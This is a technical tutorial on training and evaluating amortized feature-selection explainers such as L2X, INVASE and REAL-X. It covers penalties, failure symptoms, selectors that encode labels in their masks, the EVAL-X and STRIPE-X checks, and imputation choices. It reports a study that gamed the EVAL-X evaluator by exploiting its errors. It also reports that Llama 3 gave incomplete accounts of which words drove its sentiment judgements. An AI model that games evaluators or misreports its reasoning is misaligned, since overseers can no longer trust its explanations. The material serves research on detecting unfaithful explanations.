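$$\mathcal{L}_L=\mathbb{E}_{z^1,\dots,z^L\sim p_\gamma(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}p_\theta(y\mid x,z^l)\right].$$

The bound comes from *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015), which also weights each term to correct for sampling from an auxiliary network. LEX samples from the selector itself, so it doesn't need these weights.

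In the two-mask case with $L=2$, both masks are good in a quarter of steps, both are bad in another quarter, and the remaining half have one of each, with an average probability of 0.5. The bound is

$$\tfrac14\log 0.9+\tfrac12\log 0.5+\tfrac14\log 0.1=-0.95,$$

between the Jensen bound of −1.20 and the log-likelihood of −0.69. Ten masks give −0.73. The remaining gap shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/L$, a result that *Explainability as statistical inference* takes from *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* (2018).

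The average also changes how the predictor learns, because the predictor's gradient now weights each mask in proportion to the label's probability under that mask. When a step draws one good and one bad mask, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the predictor learns little from the bad one. A larger $L$ also brings back the fractional optima of the exact likelihood, which is a reason to keep $L$ small if the scores should be near 0 and 1.

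With random imputation, one can draw $K$ completed inputs for each mask and average over these as well as over the $L$ masks, which takes $LK$ predictor passes per input. The LEX experiments used $L=10$ and $K=1$.

### A full training loop

Before training, the practitioner chooses the source of the labels, the imputation method, the limit on mask size and the gradient estimator. Training then repeats the following steps.

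1. Draw a batch of inputs with their labels, or with the target model's outputs in post-hoc training.
2. Run the selector on each input to obtain its selection probabilities.
3. Draw $L$ masks per input from those probabilities, along with the soft masks that the estimator requires.
4. Fill in the hidden features and run the predictor on the completed inputs.
5. Compute the importance-weighted bound, or the Jensen bound if $L=1$.
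6. Update the predictor. In joint training, use the gradient of the bound from step 5. In REAL-X, draw separate masks that show each feature with probability ½ and use the predictor's log-probability on those. Skip this step if the predictor is fixed.
7. Estimate the selector's gradient, subtract the exact gradient of the penalty if there is one, and update the selector.
8. At regular intervals, record the selection rate and the accuracy on held-out data.

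Joint training has to alternate steps 6 and 7 because the predictor learns from the masks the selector currently draws. REAL-X can also train the predictor first, and Jethani and colleagues compared both orders on three synthetic data sets. They scored the selected features by how well a separately trained predictor ranked positive cases above negative ones (AUROC, where 1 is perfect). Alternating gave 0.774, 0.804 and 0.873, and training the predictor first gave 0.778, 0.801 and 0.872.

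The two approaches differ little, but training the predictor first is usually more convenient because the user can check its accuracy on masked inputs before relying on it and can reuse it for every value of $\lambda$.

The LEX experiments used 1,000 training passes through the synthetic data and 100 through the two-panel digit images, with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. For photographs of faces, the selector chose among 1,024 squares of 4 × 4 pixels rather than 16,384 single pixels. Having fewer choices reduces noise in the selector's gradient but makes the map coarser.

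### Choosing lambda or a selection rate

Fixing the number of selected features at $k$ makes methods easier to compare. To sample exactly $k$ features, one can add Gumbel noise $G_i$ to each feature's log-weight and keep the features with the $k$ largest totals. Penalizing the number of selected features instead lets the mask size vary from input to input, but finding a good penalty weight $\lambda$ requires several training runs.

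The largest possible gain in prediction limits the range of per-pixel penalties worth trying. If ten classes are equally common, guessing without any features gives an average log-probability of −2.30 and perfect prediction gives 0, so the features can add at most 2.30. On the two-panel digit images, a 10% mask contains 157 of the 1,568 pixels. A penalty above 2.30/157, or about 0.015 per pixel, therefore makes an empty mask score better than any mask of that size.

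Programs differ in how they scale the penalty. Jethani and colleagues report $\lambda=5$ for REAL-X on MNIST. If the penalty were 5 per pixel, selecting a single pixel would add more to the loss than all 784 could remove, yet the selected pixels trace whole digits. The code almost certainly divides the penalty by the number of pixels, which would make it about 0.006 per pixel.

Jethani and colleagues train at several mask-size settings within the plausible range and keep the one with the smallest masks whose accuracy is within 5% of that of a model trained on all features. This rule is safe only if the predictor cannot infer the label from which features were selected. On MNIST, the rule led to $k=1$ for L2X, which reached 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel.

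A value of $\lambda$ also transfers poorly between imputation methods, as the test on the two-panel images showed. A feature is worth selecting only if it improves on its replacement by enough to outweigh the penalty, so changing the replacement changes the gain from showing each pixel.

A second test on these images compared REINFORCE without a baseline, Gumbel-softmax and REBAR under three kinds of imputation, with $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10. Accuracy and selection quality were similar for all three estimators, but each needed a different $\lambda$ to reach the same selection rate. On this evidence, the choice of estimator matters less than the choice of imputation, and $\lambda$ needs retuning when either changes. But the test used only one data set of small images, and estimators have differed more on other tasks. In *MuProp* (2015), for example, an unbiased estimator clearly outperformed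 the straight-through estimator on some tasks.

### Symptoms of failed training

If the selector keeps every feature, the penalty is usually too weak, and raising $\lambda$ or fixing $k$ will solve the problem. A fixed predictor trained only on whole inputs can also cause this, because its accuracy may collapse when any feature is missing, which makes every feature look valuable. In that case, a stronger penalty would hide the symptom without fixing the predictor, so a new predictor should be trained on masked inputs.

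If the selector returns an empty mask for every input, $\lambda$ is probably above the bound just described. If $\lambda$ is not too high, the penalty may have driven the selection probabilities to zero before the predictor learned anything, or the useful features may help only in combination. Training the predictor first addresses the first problem. Starting from high selection probabilities and raising $\lambda$ gradually helps with both.

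Sometimes the selector selects the same pixels for every input. INVASE did this on MNIST, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation in high dimensions. The predictor still reached 93.1% accuracy because a fixed set of well-placed pixels is enough to recognise most digits, so the failure can't be detected from accuracy alone. One can test for it by swapping masks between images. If accuracy barely changes, the selections don't depend on the input. More masks per step, a lower-variance estimator or larger patches should strengthen the signal that distinguishes inputs.

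If scores stay between 0 and 1 late in training, the remedy is to lower the temperature or switch from the straight-through estimator to an unbiased one. If the scores still don't approach 0 or 1, the cause may be features that can substitute for each other or a selector with too little capacity.

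## Detecting and preventing selectors that encode the answer in the mask

A selector can reach high accuracy with very small masks and still not show which features matter. For example, the one-pixel L2X selector that Jethani and colleagues trained on MNIST in 2021 reached 96.0% accuracy, close to the 97.8% of a network that received whole images.

A single pixel contains little information about a digit. But the selector receives the whole image, so it can classify the digit itself and then select a pixel that it reserves for that class. The predictor trains alongside the selector and learns which pixels go with which digit. This is called *encoding*, in which the choice of features conveys information about the target beyond what their values convey. The map is worthless as an explanation because the selected pixel only has to differ between classes and need not be relevant to the digit.

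### How much a mask can carry

A selector that encodes the answer in its mask needs a different mask for each message. In a 784-pixel image, 785 masks show at most one pixel (784 show a single pixel and one shows none). Another 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 masks show two pixels, so 307,721 show at most two. Encoding which of ten digits an image contains takes only ten masks. In a two-class problem, a mask showing at most one pixel can encode the probability of a class to within a tenth of a percentage point. With at most two pixels, there are enough masks to assign five different ones to each of the 60,000 training images.

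L2X's selector has somewhat less room to encode the class in the mask, because L2X hides pixels by multiplying them by zero. If black pixels also have the value zero, selecting any one of them gives the predictor the same blank image, so the selector has to use lit pixels. A typical digit has about 150 lit pixels, and the selector needs only one from the group reserved for that class.

### Why joint training favours encoding

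Jethani and colleagues prove that encoding is the best solution to the joint objective under certain assumptions, not merely a possible one. The assumptions are:

- the input determines the label without noise;
- there are at least as many features as classes;
- the predictor can tell a hidden feature from a shown one, for instance because hidden features get a symbol that no real feature can take;
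- the penalty grows with the number of features shown;
- both networks are flexible enough to represent any function.

Every best solution then shows at most one feature per input. Their proof counts bits, but a replacement argument gives the same result:

1. Assign each class a feature of its own.
2. Take any selector and predictor. It is enough to consider selectors that choose one mask per input, since the penalised Jensen bound always has a maximum of that kind.
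3. Leave the inputs with an empty mask alone. On every other input, replace the mask with the single feature assigned to the input's class, and let the predictor give that class a probability of 1 when it receives this mask.
4. The log-probability on the changed inputs is now 0, the highest possible value, and their masks have the smallest non-empty size. The objective has therefore not fallen, and it has risen if any of the old masks showed two or more features.

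The argument holds for every positive $\lambda$, so no choice of penalty prevents encoding. When labels are noisy, the selector has to transmit probabilities instead of classes. A further lemma shows that if these probabilities take $n$ different values across inputs, masks of size at most $J$ suffice as long as there are at least $n$ such masks.

A second result concerns *control flow features*, whose only effect on the target is to determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give a medical example. Troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, can determine which scan to consult for a patient with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, cardiac imaging helps predict whether the patient will die. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. An explanation that shows the relevant scan but not the troponin value leaves out the reason that scan was relevant.

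The proof assumes that the label's distribution comes from a decision tree. The tree branches on control flow features, and each leaf has a different set of features that determine the label's probabilities. If a selector shows the leaf's features and the control flow features on the input's path, the predictor can compute the correct probabilities from their values. If a selector shows only the leaf's features, the predictor can still compute them, because the mask identifies the leaf. Both selectors have the same likelihood, but the second has a lower penalty, so it scores better on the objective whenever $\lambda$ is positive.

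This lemma holds even when labels are noisy, but it proves less than its wording suggests because it compares only two selectors. The overall optimum may be a code that drops leaf features as well. L2X limits mask size instead of penalizing it, so the argument applies to L2X only when the limit is tight. When the limit is loose, the L2X objective favors neither including nor omitting the control flow feature.

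### A surrogate trained on random masks

REAL-X prevents the selector from encoding the answer in the mask by training the predictor on random masks instead of the selector's. A predictor trained this way is called a *surrogate*. In its training data, a given pixel is visible just as often in images of 3s as in images of 8s, so the predictor can't learn to infer the digit from the positions of the visible pixels.

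For any given subset of features, the expected log-probability of the label is highest when the surrogate outputs the label's true distribution given those features' values. The training objective averages this quantity over all subsets, so it is highest when the surrogate is right for each of them. A perfectly trained surrogate therefore gives the label's true distribution for any subset, and a selector's mask should be judged by that distribution.

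Jethani and colleagues use the surrogate in two ways. EVAL-X checks a finished selector by training a surrogate separately, giving it the features that the selector shows, and comparing the surrogate's accuracy with that of the selector's own predictor. REAL-X uses a surrogate as the predictor, so the selector can raise the objective only by showing features whose values are informative.

To separate the effect of the surrogate from that of the optimiser, they also built BASE-X, which uses the same gradient estimator and penalty as REAL-X but trains the predictor jointly. The results on MNIST were:

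| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | EVAL-X accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's 11.4% accuracy is what always answering "1" would give, since 1,135 of the 10,000 test digits are ones. BASE-X selected only a few pixels or none for some 1s and 7s. REAL-X selected pixels along the digit or in regions that distinguish it from other digits.

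The synthetic data test the control flow lemma directly, because the eleventh number decides which of the other ten affect the label. Each method was trained on 10,000 rows from each of three versions of the data, and the table gives the three results in order.

| Method | Control flow feature selected | Share of relevant features selected | Share of selected features that are irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
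| REAL-X | 100%, 100%, 100% | 98.4%, 96.7%, 93.5% | 10.7%, 6.3%, 2.6% |
| INVASE | 41.1%, 47.2%, 37.6% | 80.6%, 80.4%, 86.3% | 1.3%, 3.1%, 1.1% |
| L2X | 24.3%, 31.2%, 61.5% | 78.5%, 81.1%, 81.0% | 22.0%, 20.2%, 19.0% |
| BASE-X | 35.0%, 24.5%, 27.2% | 84.7%, 75.6%, 83.5% | 1.3%, 1.6%, 1.1% |

According to the lemma, a fully optimised joint method with a penalty would select the control flow feature in 0% of rows. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's higher rates to incomplete optimisation. L2X could select four of the eleven features in the first two versions and five in the third, so a random choice would include the control flow feature in 36% or 45% of rows. Some of L2X's actual rates are above chance and some are below. Of these results, the contrast between REAL-X and BASE-X is the strongest evidence that the surrogate accounts for the difference in rates.

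REAL-X selected a higher share of irrelevant features than INVASE, for two possible reasons. Jethani and colleagues point to the requirement that the predictor work from random selections. But they also chose the per-feature penalty $\lambda$ separately for each method by accuracy, which gave REAL-X 0.05 or 0.1 and INVASE 0.15 or 0.2. A lower penalty lets in more features of little value, and the error was smallest in the version where REAL-X had the higher of its two penalties.

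The third test used chest X-rays, half of them showing an enlarged heart, and the selectors chose among squares of 16 × 16 pixels. L2X reached 75.0% accuracy with its own predictor but 54.0% under EVAL-X, and BASE-X fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. Both EVAL-X scores are barely above guessing. Two radiologists then viewed the selections for 50 of the X-rays in random order and ranked the four methods by whether the selected regions would be sufficient for the diagnosis. The mean ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. The radiologists clearly preferred REAL-X, but their rankings measure how plausible the selections are, and a network may not have used the regions where a radiologist would look.

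### Where the surrogate is unreliable

The guarantee applies to a perfectly trained surrogate. Eleven features have only 2,048 subsets, so Jethani and colleagues could check EVAL-X against a separate network trained on each subset. EVAL-X's AUROC was at most 0.027 lower than that of the separate networks. REAL-X ranked first on all three data sets under both measures, although the two measures ranked L2X and INVASE in opposite orders on one data set.

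That check is infeasible with 784 pixels, and the surrogate's training masks cover the possible subsets very unevenly. If each pixel is visible with probability ½, the number of visible pixels averages 392 with a standard deviation of 14. Nearly all training masks therefore show between 350 and 434 pixels, and a mask with a single visible pixel never occurs in practice. L2X's score of 11.4% is thus an extrapolation and doesn't measure how much information its one pixel conveys. The verdict is still surely right, since one pixel can't identify a digit.

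INVASE's 50.3% is harder to interpret because its masks hardly varied between images, and a mask that never changes can't encode the answer. To the extent that its masks were constant, the drop from 93.1% reflects the surrogate's errors on unfamiliar masks rather than encoding. A simple way to improve the surrogate's training is to draw a selection rate uniformly between 0 and 1 and then draw the mask at that rate, so that training covers small masks as well as medium ones.

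### Showing only one side of the evidence

Even a perfect surrogate can give a misleading probability if the selector hides the evidence against a class. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) describes a hospital discharge note that contains the phrase "denies chest pain". The patient's chance of readmission might be 55% given the whole note, but it might appear to be 80% if the selector hides the word "denies".

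The effect depends on the selector's training target. Suppose that half of all patients are readmitted to hospital, and that a note reports chest pain and a normal heart test. The probability of readmission is 0.80 given the chest pain alone, 0.23 given the normal test alone, and 0.55 given both. The surrogate outputs exactly these probabilities. The last two columns give the expected log-probability, without any penalty, when the target is the single class "readmitted" and when it is the pair of probabilities 0.55 and 0.45.

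| Evidence shown | Probability of readmission | Target "readmitted" | Target 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.693 |
| Chest pain | 0.80 | **−0.22** | −0.85 |
| Normal test | 0.23 | −1.45 | −0.92 |
| Both | 0.55 | −0.60 | **−0.688** |

When the target is the single class, the best mask shows the chest pain and hides the test, so a reader would infer a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.55. That mask is worse than an empty one when the target is the probabilities. A penalty above about 0.003 per feature would then make the empty mask the best choice, which is reasonable for a note whose evidence nearly cancels out.

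A single class commonly becomes the target when a practitioner trains the selector on the target model's top class instead of its probabilities, or when the explanation method receives the class to be explained as an input, as LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM do. If that class is the true label, the masked inputs can predict the label better than the whole input does. In the example, the method would show the chest pain for patients who were readmitted and the normal test for the others, for an average of −0.24 against −0.688 with everything visible. *Don't be fooled* proves that this can't happen on average when the method receives only the input, although the masks can still make the top class look too likely for individual inputs.

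REAL-X selectors receive only the input, and training on labels from the data averages over the labels of similar inputs. This corresponds to the last column of the table, so REAL-X has no built-in preference for one-sided evidence. Its results in *Don't be fooled* were uneven. The study ranked ten methods by a separately trained surrogate's log-likelihood, averaged over masks that show the top-scoring 0% to 100% of features. Methods that needed a class received the predicted one. REAL-X came first on electrocardiograms, at −0.068 against −0.069 for Grad-CAM, and ninth on retinal photographs. On discharge notes, it failed to train with any of the five penalties tested.

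### Encoded explanations that pass EVAL-X

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) tried to get high EVAL-X scores with explanations that ignore how the model reached its prediction. They used movie reviews and a classifier with 92.5% accuracy, and counted an explanation as detected if its EVAL-X accuracy was more than 10% lower.

Their first method counts how often each word occurs in positive and in negative training reviews. For a new review, it takes the classifier's predicted label and outputs the words in the review whose counts most favour that label. EVAL-X accuracy was 61.5% with one word, 77.6% with five, 83.7% with ten and 92.4% with a hundred. EVAL-X therefore detected the method with one or five words, but not with ten or more.

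The second method searches for the evaluator's errors and biases. With access to the EVAL-X network, it selects any single word for which the network predicts the desired label, so its score matches the classifier's accuracy by construction. To apply the method without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of EVAL-X from different random seeds and chose words by majority vote. Selecting one word this way gave 84.0% accuracy under EVAL-X, compared with 89.0% for the label that the vote conveyed.

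The two attacks expose different weaknesses. Words whose counts favour a label, such as "terrible" for a negative review, are real evidence, and EVAL-X is right to predict from them. The first attack shows that a high score does not guarantee a faithful account of the classifier, which may have relied on entirely different words. The selection is also one-sided, because a method that knows the prediction leaves out words that contradict it.

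The second attack shows a risk for any selector trained against a fixed network. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, construct an extreme case. Two of four features are pure noise, and a badly trained surrogate outputs class 1 whenever it receives only the first noise feature and class 0 whenever it receives only the second. A selector that knows the label can get a perfect score by showing the surrogate the matching noise feature.

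REAL-X may have a mild form of this problem. Its accuracy on MNIST falls from 93.8% with its own predictor to 86.7% with EVAL-X, probably because the selector trained against that predictor and partly adapted to its errors. A code that only one of the two networks has learned can't explain the drop, because both have the same training objective.

### A formal definition of encoding

Until 2024 the literature described encoding by example. Puli and colleagues define it through conditional dependence. Write $x_v$ for the features that mask $v$ shows, and let $E_v$ be 1 if the selector chooses that mask for the input and 0 otherwise. The selector encodes if, for some set of masks and values that occurs with positive probability,

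$$p(y\mid x_v=a,\;E_v=1)\;\neq\;p(y\mid x_v=a).$$

The right-hand side is the label's distribution given only the values of the selected features. The left-hand side also conditions on the selector having chosen those features. If the two differ, the choice gives information about the label beyond what the values provide.

A selector can encode the answer in its mask only if two conditions hold. The visible values must leave it uncertain whether the selector would choose that mask, and the choice must provide information about the label that the values don't. A selector that always shows the same features fails the first condition, and one that chooses between masks by a coin flip fails the second, so neither encodes the answer.

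Some sensible-looking maps encode the answer under this definition. For example, a selector might show exactly the lit pixels of each digit. The lit pixels of a 3 are also lit in many 8s, but the mask reveals that every other pixel is dark, which distinguishes it from an 8. It therefore matters how much a map encodes, as well as whether it does.

The paper's main example has three fair coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label equals $a$ with probability 0.9 if $c=1$ and equals $b$ with probability 0.9 if $c=0$, so $c$ is a control flow feature. The next table compares four selectors by the average log-probability of the label, first with a predictor trained on the selector's own masks and then with a perfect surrogate.

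| The selector shows | Predictor trained on these masks | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ in every case | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| $a$ in every case | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| $a$ if $c=1$, $b$ if $c=0$ | −0.33 | −0.44 |
| $a$ and $c$ if $c=1$, $b$ and $c$ if $c=0$ | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The third selector encodes the answer in its mask. When it shows $a=1$, the surrogate gives label 1 a probability of 0.7, because it accounts for cases where $b$ determines the label. The true probability is 0.9, because the selector shows $a$ only when $a$ determines the label. The other three selectors have the same score in both columns.

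Whether REAL-X solves the problem in this example depends on $\lambda$. With a jointly trained predictor, the third selector beats the fourth at every positive $\lambda$, since both score −0.33 and the third shows one feature fewer. With a surrogate, adding the control flow feature $c$ to the mask raises the score by 0.12, so REAL-X includes it if $\lambda$ is below 0.12. Between 0.12 and 0.25, the third selector, which encodes the answer, scores best, and above 0.25 an empty mask does. The third selector also wins if the user limits the mask to one feature. Replacing the predictor with a surrogate therefore removes the incentive to encode, but a tight limit on mask size can still exclude a control flow feature.

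Puli and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. On data with five binary features and the same structure, REAL-X limited to one feature matched the encoding selector on at least 80% of inputs. They also built images from four patches, with two patches of colour on the left and two photographs of cats or dogs on the right. The colour determined which photograph set the label. When limited to one patch, REAL-X showed the relevant photograph and hid the colour in every image.

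### Measuring the leak

EVAL-X guarantees that a selector doesn't encode only if the selector reaches the highest possible score. The visible values then predict the label as well as the whole input does, so the choice of mask adds no information about the label. Puli and colleagues call this guarantee weak detection. EVAL-X lacks strong detection, which requires every encoding selector to score below every non-encoding one. Below the maximum, an encoding selector can outscore a non-encoding one, as the third selector does the second in the coin example. ROAR lacks even weak detection. In the coin example, the features left after removing the third selector's choice are independent of the label, so ROAR gives that selector its best possible score.

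Their own measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts an estimate of the leak:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}=\text{EVAL-X}-\alpha\,\varphi,\qquad \varphi=\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v;\,y\mid x_v=a)\big].$$

$I$ is the mutual information between the label and the choice of mask, given the visible values. It is zero exactly when the selector doesn't encode. The third selector in the coin example has $\varphi = 0.10$, so its score falls from −0.44 to about −2.5 with $\alpha=20$, the value used in the experiments. To estimate $\varphi$, one trains two classifiers to predict from the visible values whether the selector chose this mask, one of which also receives the label, and compares their outputs.

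STRIPE-X also comes with a fixed reference point. A selector that doesn't encode can't score below the negative entropy of the label, which is −0.69 for two equally common classes, so a lower score indicates encoding. On the cat and dog images, the scores were:

| Selector | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and relevant animal | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Same animal patch in every image | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
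| Relevant animal only (encodes) | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

A selector that scores above −0.69 may still encode the answer. In the proof of strong detection, $\alpha$ can depend on how much the selector encodes, so at any fixed $\alpha$ a small enough leak goes undetected. Estimation error can also hide a leak. The scores in the last row imply an estimated leak of (0.87 − 0.41)/20 = 0.023, but the true value would be about 0.22 if the two colours are equally common and the two animals independent. STRIPE-X still detected this selector, but one that encodes less could pass if the estimate is too low by a factor of ten.

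STRIPE-X applies to any method that outputs a subset of the input. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to judge the sentiment of short reviews and list every word it had relied on. Each review used one adjective for a day and another for a movie, and some ended with an instruction to swap the adjectives. On more than 70% of the reviews, the model listed the adjective that applied to the movie but not the closing sentence that determined which adjective applied. The model's STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

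Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found that some widely used quality metrics score a damaged explanation higher than an intact one. Their test adds up the effects that an explanation assigns to the features and measures how closely the sum matches the model's predictions on new data. Nothing in this test is trained, so no network can learn a code. But the test requires explanations that assign each feature an effect, which a mask does not do.

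### A checking procedure

The following checks go from the cheapest to the most demanding.

1. Confirm that the selector receives only the input. In post-hoc training, use the target model's probabilities as the target, not its top class.
2. Compute the selection rate and look at a sample of masks. Accuracy close to that of the full input from one or two pixels is almost certainly encoding.
3. Train a surrogate that had no part in training the selector, on masks that include the sizes the selector uses. Test it on the full input and on a few fixed masks, and compare it with networks trained on each of those masks alone. If it does much worse than they do, fix the surrogate before going further.
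4. Freeze the selector, train a new predictor on its masks, and compare the two networks' log-likelihoods on held-out data. With perfect networks the difference is zero if the selector doesn't encode. In the coin example it is 0.12. The selector's own predictor can stand in for the new one after joint training, but not in REAL-X, where it is itself a surrogate.
5. Use the surrogate to score a fixed mask and random masks of the same size as the selector's. A fixed mask can't encode, so if it also shows a gap in step 4, the surrogate is at fault.
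6. Lower $\lambda$ or allow one or two more features, and retrain. If a feature that was absent now appears in nearly every mask and the surrogate's log-likelihood jumps, it is probably a control flow feature that the earlier limit had excluded.
7. Plant a control flow feature. In a copy of the training images, add a coloured patch that decides which of two regions determines the label, and check whether a selector trained with the same settings shows the patch.
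8. If the map will support an important decision, estimate STRIPE-X as well. Reject the selector if the score is below the negative entropy of the label, and treat a higher score as inconclusive.

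## Choosing what replaces the hidden features

A convolutional network trained on photographs needs a number for every pixel, and no number means "missing". Hiding a patch therefore means replacing it with other pixels, and the prediction depends on the replacement. Text models can often drop the hidden words because they accept texts of any length. Vision transformers can drop hidden patches because they treat an image as a set of patches. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of masked images that a vision transformer still classifies correctly after discarding the hidden patches, but that ResNet-50, a convolutional network, gets wrong. Dropping patches does not prevent encoding, because the transformer still receives the positions of the remaining patches.

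For networks of fixed input size, the ideal is to average over everything the hidden features could have been:

$$p(y\mid x_z)=\int p_\theta(y\mid x_z,x_{1-z})\;p(x_{1-z}\mid x_z)\,dx_{1-z}.$$

Here $x_z$ holds the shown values and $x_{1-z}$ the hidden ones. The formula averages the predictions over every way of filling in the hidden features, weighting each by its probability given the shown features. If the predictor gives the right probabilities on whole inputs, this average is the right probability given the shown features alone. Computing it requires the distribution $p(x_{1-z}\mid x_z)$, which nobody knows for photographs. The available methods approximate this distribution, using very different amounts of computation.

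### A case with two features

Suppose a table records whether each day falls in the winter half of the year and whether it is freezing, and the label is whether a building's heating is on. A network trained on whole rows gives these probabilities:

| Day | Share of days | Probability of heating |
|---|---|---|
| Winter, freezing | 40% | 0.90 |
| Winter, not freezing | 10% | 0.30 |
| Summer, not freezing | 50% | 0.10 |
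| Summer, freezing | 0% | 0.20 |

The last probability is arbitrary, because the training data contain no such day. Let 1 stand for winter and for freezing, and 0 for their opposites. For a freezing winter day, the replacement methods give the following predictions:

| Features shown | Ideal average | Constant 0 | Constant 0 with a surrogate | Values from a random day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
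| Freezing only | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Winter only | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Neither | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

### Constants, with and without a surrogate

Constant imputation requires no extra computation, but it assumes that the network treats the constant as neutral. That assumption fails in the example because zero means summer, so hiding the season of a freezing day makes the network evaluate a freezing summer day. Using the mean instead would produce a day that is half winter, which is no more realistic.

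Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show the same failure on brain scans. Their classifier correctly detected a tumour, but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. The classifier was a vision transformer, so that architecture does not prevent the failure if the user fills patches in instead of dropping them. Their remedy freezes the classifier and applies a linear map to its raw class scores, trained so that predictions from masked inputs match those from intact ones. On medical images, text and tables, it was often competitive with retraining the classifier. However, the map receives only the class scores, so it gives the same output for any two masked inputs with equal scores. For example, showing only "summer" and showing only "not freezing" both give 0.10 when hidden features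 are replaced with a constant 0, so the map cannot produce the ideal values of 0.10 and 0.13.

REAL-X uses a surrogate, a predictor trained on randomly masked inputs, which learns that the constant can mark a hidden feature. The fourth column of the table gives the outputs of a perfect surrogate trained with each feature shown with probability ½. It gets "freezing only" right because an input that looks like a freezing summer day must be a day with its season hidden. It gets the next two rows wrong because the constant is also a real value. Two zeros could be an actual summer day or a winter day with both features hidden, and the surrogate has to give the same output for both. Even for a summer day with both features shown, it outputs 0.24 instead of 0.10.

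A constant outside the data, such as −1, would remove this ambiguity. With continuous features, a real value almost never equals the constant exactly, so a perfect surrogate could recognise a hidden feature even if the constant lies within the data's range. But its output would have to jump at the constant, from the prediction for a particular nearby value to an average over all possible values. *Explainability as statistical inference* cites a 2021 proof that the best predictor on constant-filled inputs can be discontinuous, which makes it hard for a neural network to approximate.

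### Values from other examples

Marginal imputation picks another example at random and copies its values into the hidden places. It needs no training beyond the predictor's, and each copied value is realistic by itself. But it assumes the hidden features are independent of the shown ones, and when they are not, it builds impossible inputs. A freezing day with its season hidden becomes a summer day in half the draws, so the result of 0.55 is the average of 0.90 and 0.20, the predictor's arbitrary output for freezing summer days. If that output had been 0.80, the result would have been 0.85.

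There are two versions. *Explainability as statistical inference* copies all the hidden features from one validation example, which keeps them consistent. Ellinson and colleagues draw each hidden feature separately, so the hidden features can also contradict one another. When both features are hidden, copying them together gives the correct 0.44, while drawing them separately gives 0.34 because a fifth of the draws are freezing summer days.

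The marginal method had mixed results on correlated data. Ellinson and colleagues took features from credit card records, including bills and payments in consecutive months, and generated labels from known formulas. In the three versions where one feature switches between two formulas, their marginal method Hide&Seek recovered the relevant features better than INVASE. Its F1 scores (a combined measure of missed and wrong selections, where 100 is perfect) were 74, 81 and 71, while INVASE scored 57, 74 and 62. Without a switch, the two methods were level on two versions, but on the third Hide&Seek scored 67 and INVASE 100. Hide&Seek also blends features instead of hiding them completely, so the replacement values may not explain the whole difference.

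Restricting the donors brings the draws closer to the ideal. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) copies the hidden values from the training examples whose shown features are nearest to the input's. For the freezing day, all the nearest donors are winter days. The method works less well when a mask shows hundreds of pixels, because even the nearest example may be quite different from the input.

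### Mixture models

A mixture model summarises the training data as $K$ clusters, each with a mean and a spread for every feature. To fill in an input, one computes which clusters could have produced the shown values,

$$p(k\mid x_z)=\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x_z;\mu^k_z,\Sigma^k_z)}{\sum_{k'}\pi_{k'}\,\mathcal{N}(x_z;\mu^{k'}_z,\Sigma^{k'}_z)},$$

draws a cluster from these probabilities, and draws the hidden features from that cluster. The weight $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, and the subscript $z$ keeps only the shown features. For binary features, one replaces the normal densities with probabilities. Two clusters, winter and summer, then solve the heating example exactly, since a freezing day can only come from the winter cluster.

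The fast version assumes that features are independent within a cluster, but neighbouring pixels are not independent, so its fillings look like a blurred average with speckles. When many pixels are shown, the formula also tends to put nearly all its weight on one cluster, so the draws vary less than they should. *Explainability as statistical inference* tries several fixes, such as filling in the cluster's mean or copying from a real validation image in the cluster. The copied pixels look natural on their own but may not fit the shown pixels.

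For digit images, the paper recommends a mixture of logistic distributions, which suits whole-number brightness values. The paper's formulas need correcting before use. The Gaussian version omits $\pi_k$ from the cluster probabilities, and the logistic version adds the pixels' probabilities, which should be multiplied because the pixels are treated as independent.

### Conditional generative models

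The option that requires the most computation is a generative model that samples the hidden features given any set of shown ones. For photographs of faces, *Explainability as statistical inference* uses VAEAC, a variational autoencoder trained to do this. One network maps the shown pixels to a distribution over a latent code, and a second turns a code sampled from that distribution into values for the hidden pixels. Training the selector then requires generating at least one completion for every sampled mask.

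The method assumes that the generator fills in the hidden features accurately for the selector's masks, which may show only 10% of an image. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found problems with much less of the image hidden. It uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint the patches that an importance map ranks highest. It repaints whole patches because the generator had trouble with scattered single pixels. It also repaints at most half of the image, because beyond that the generator often reached the requested class simply by adding another object.

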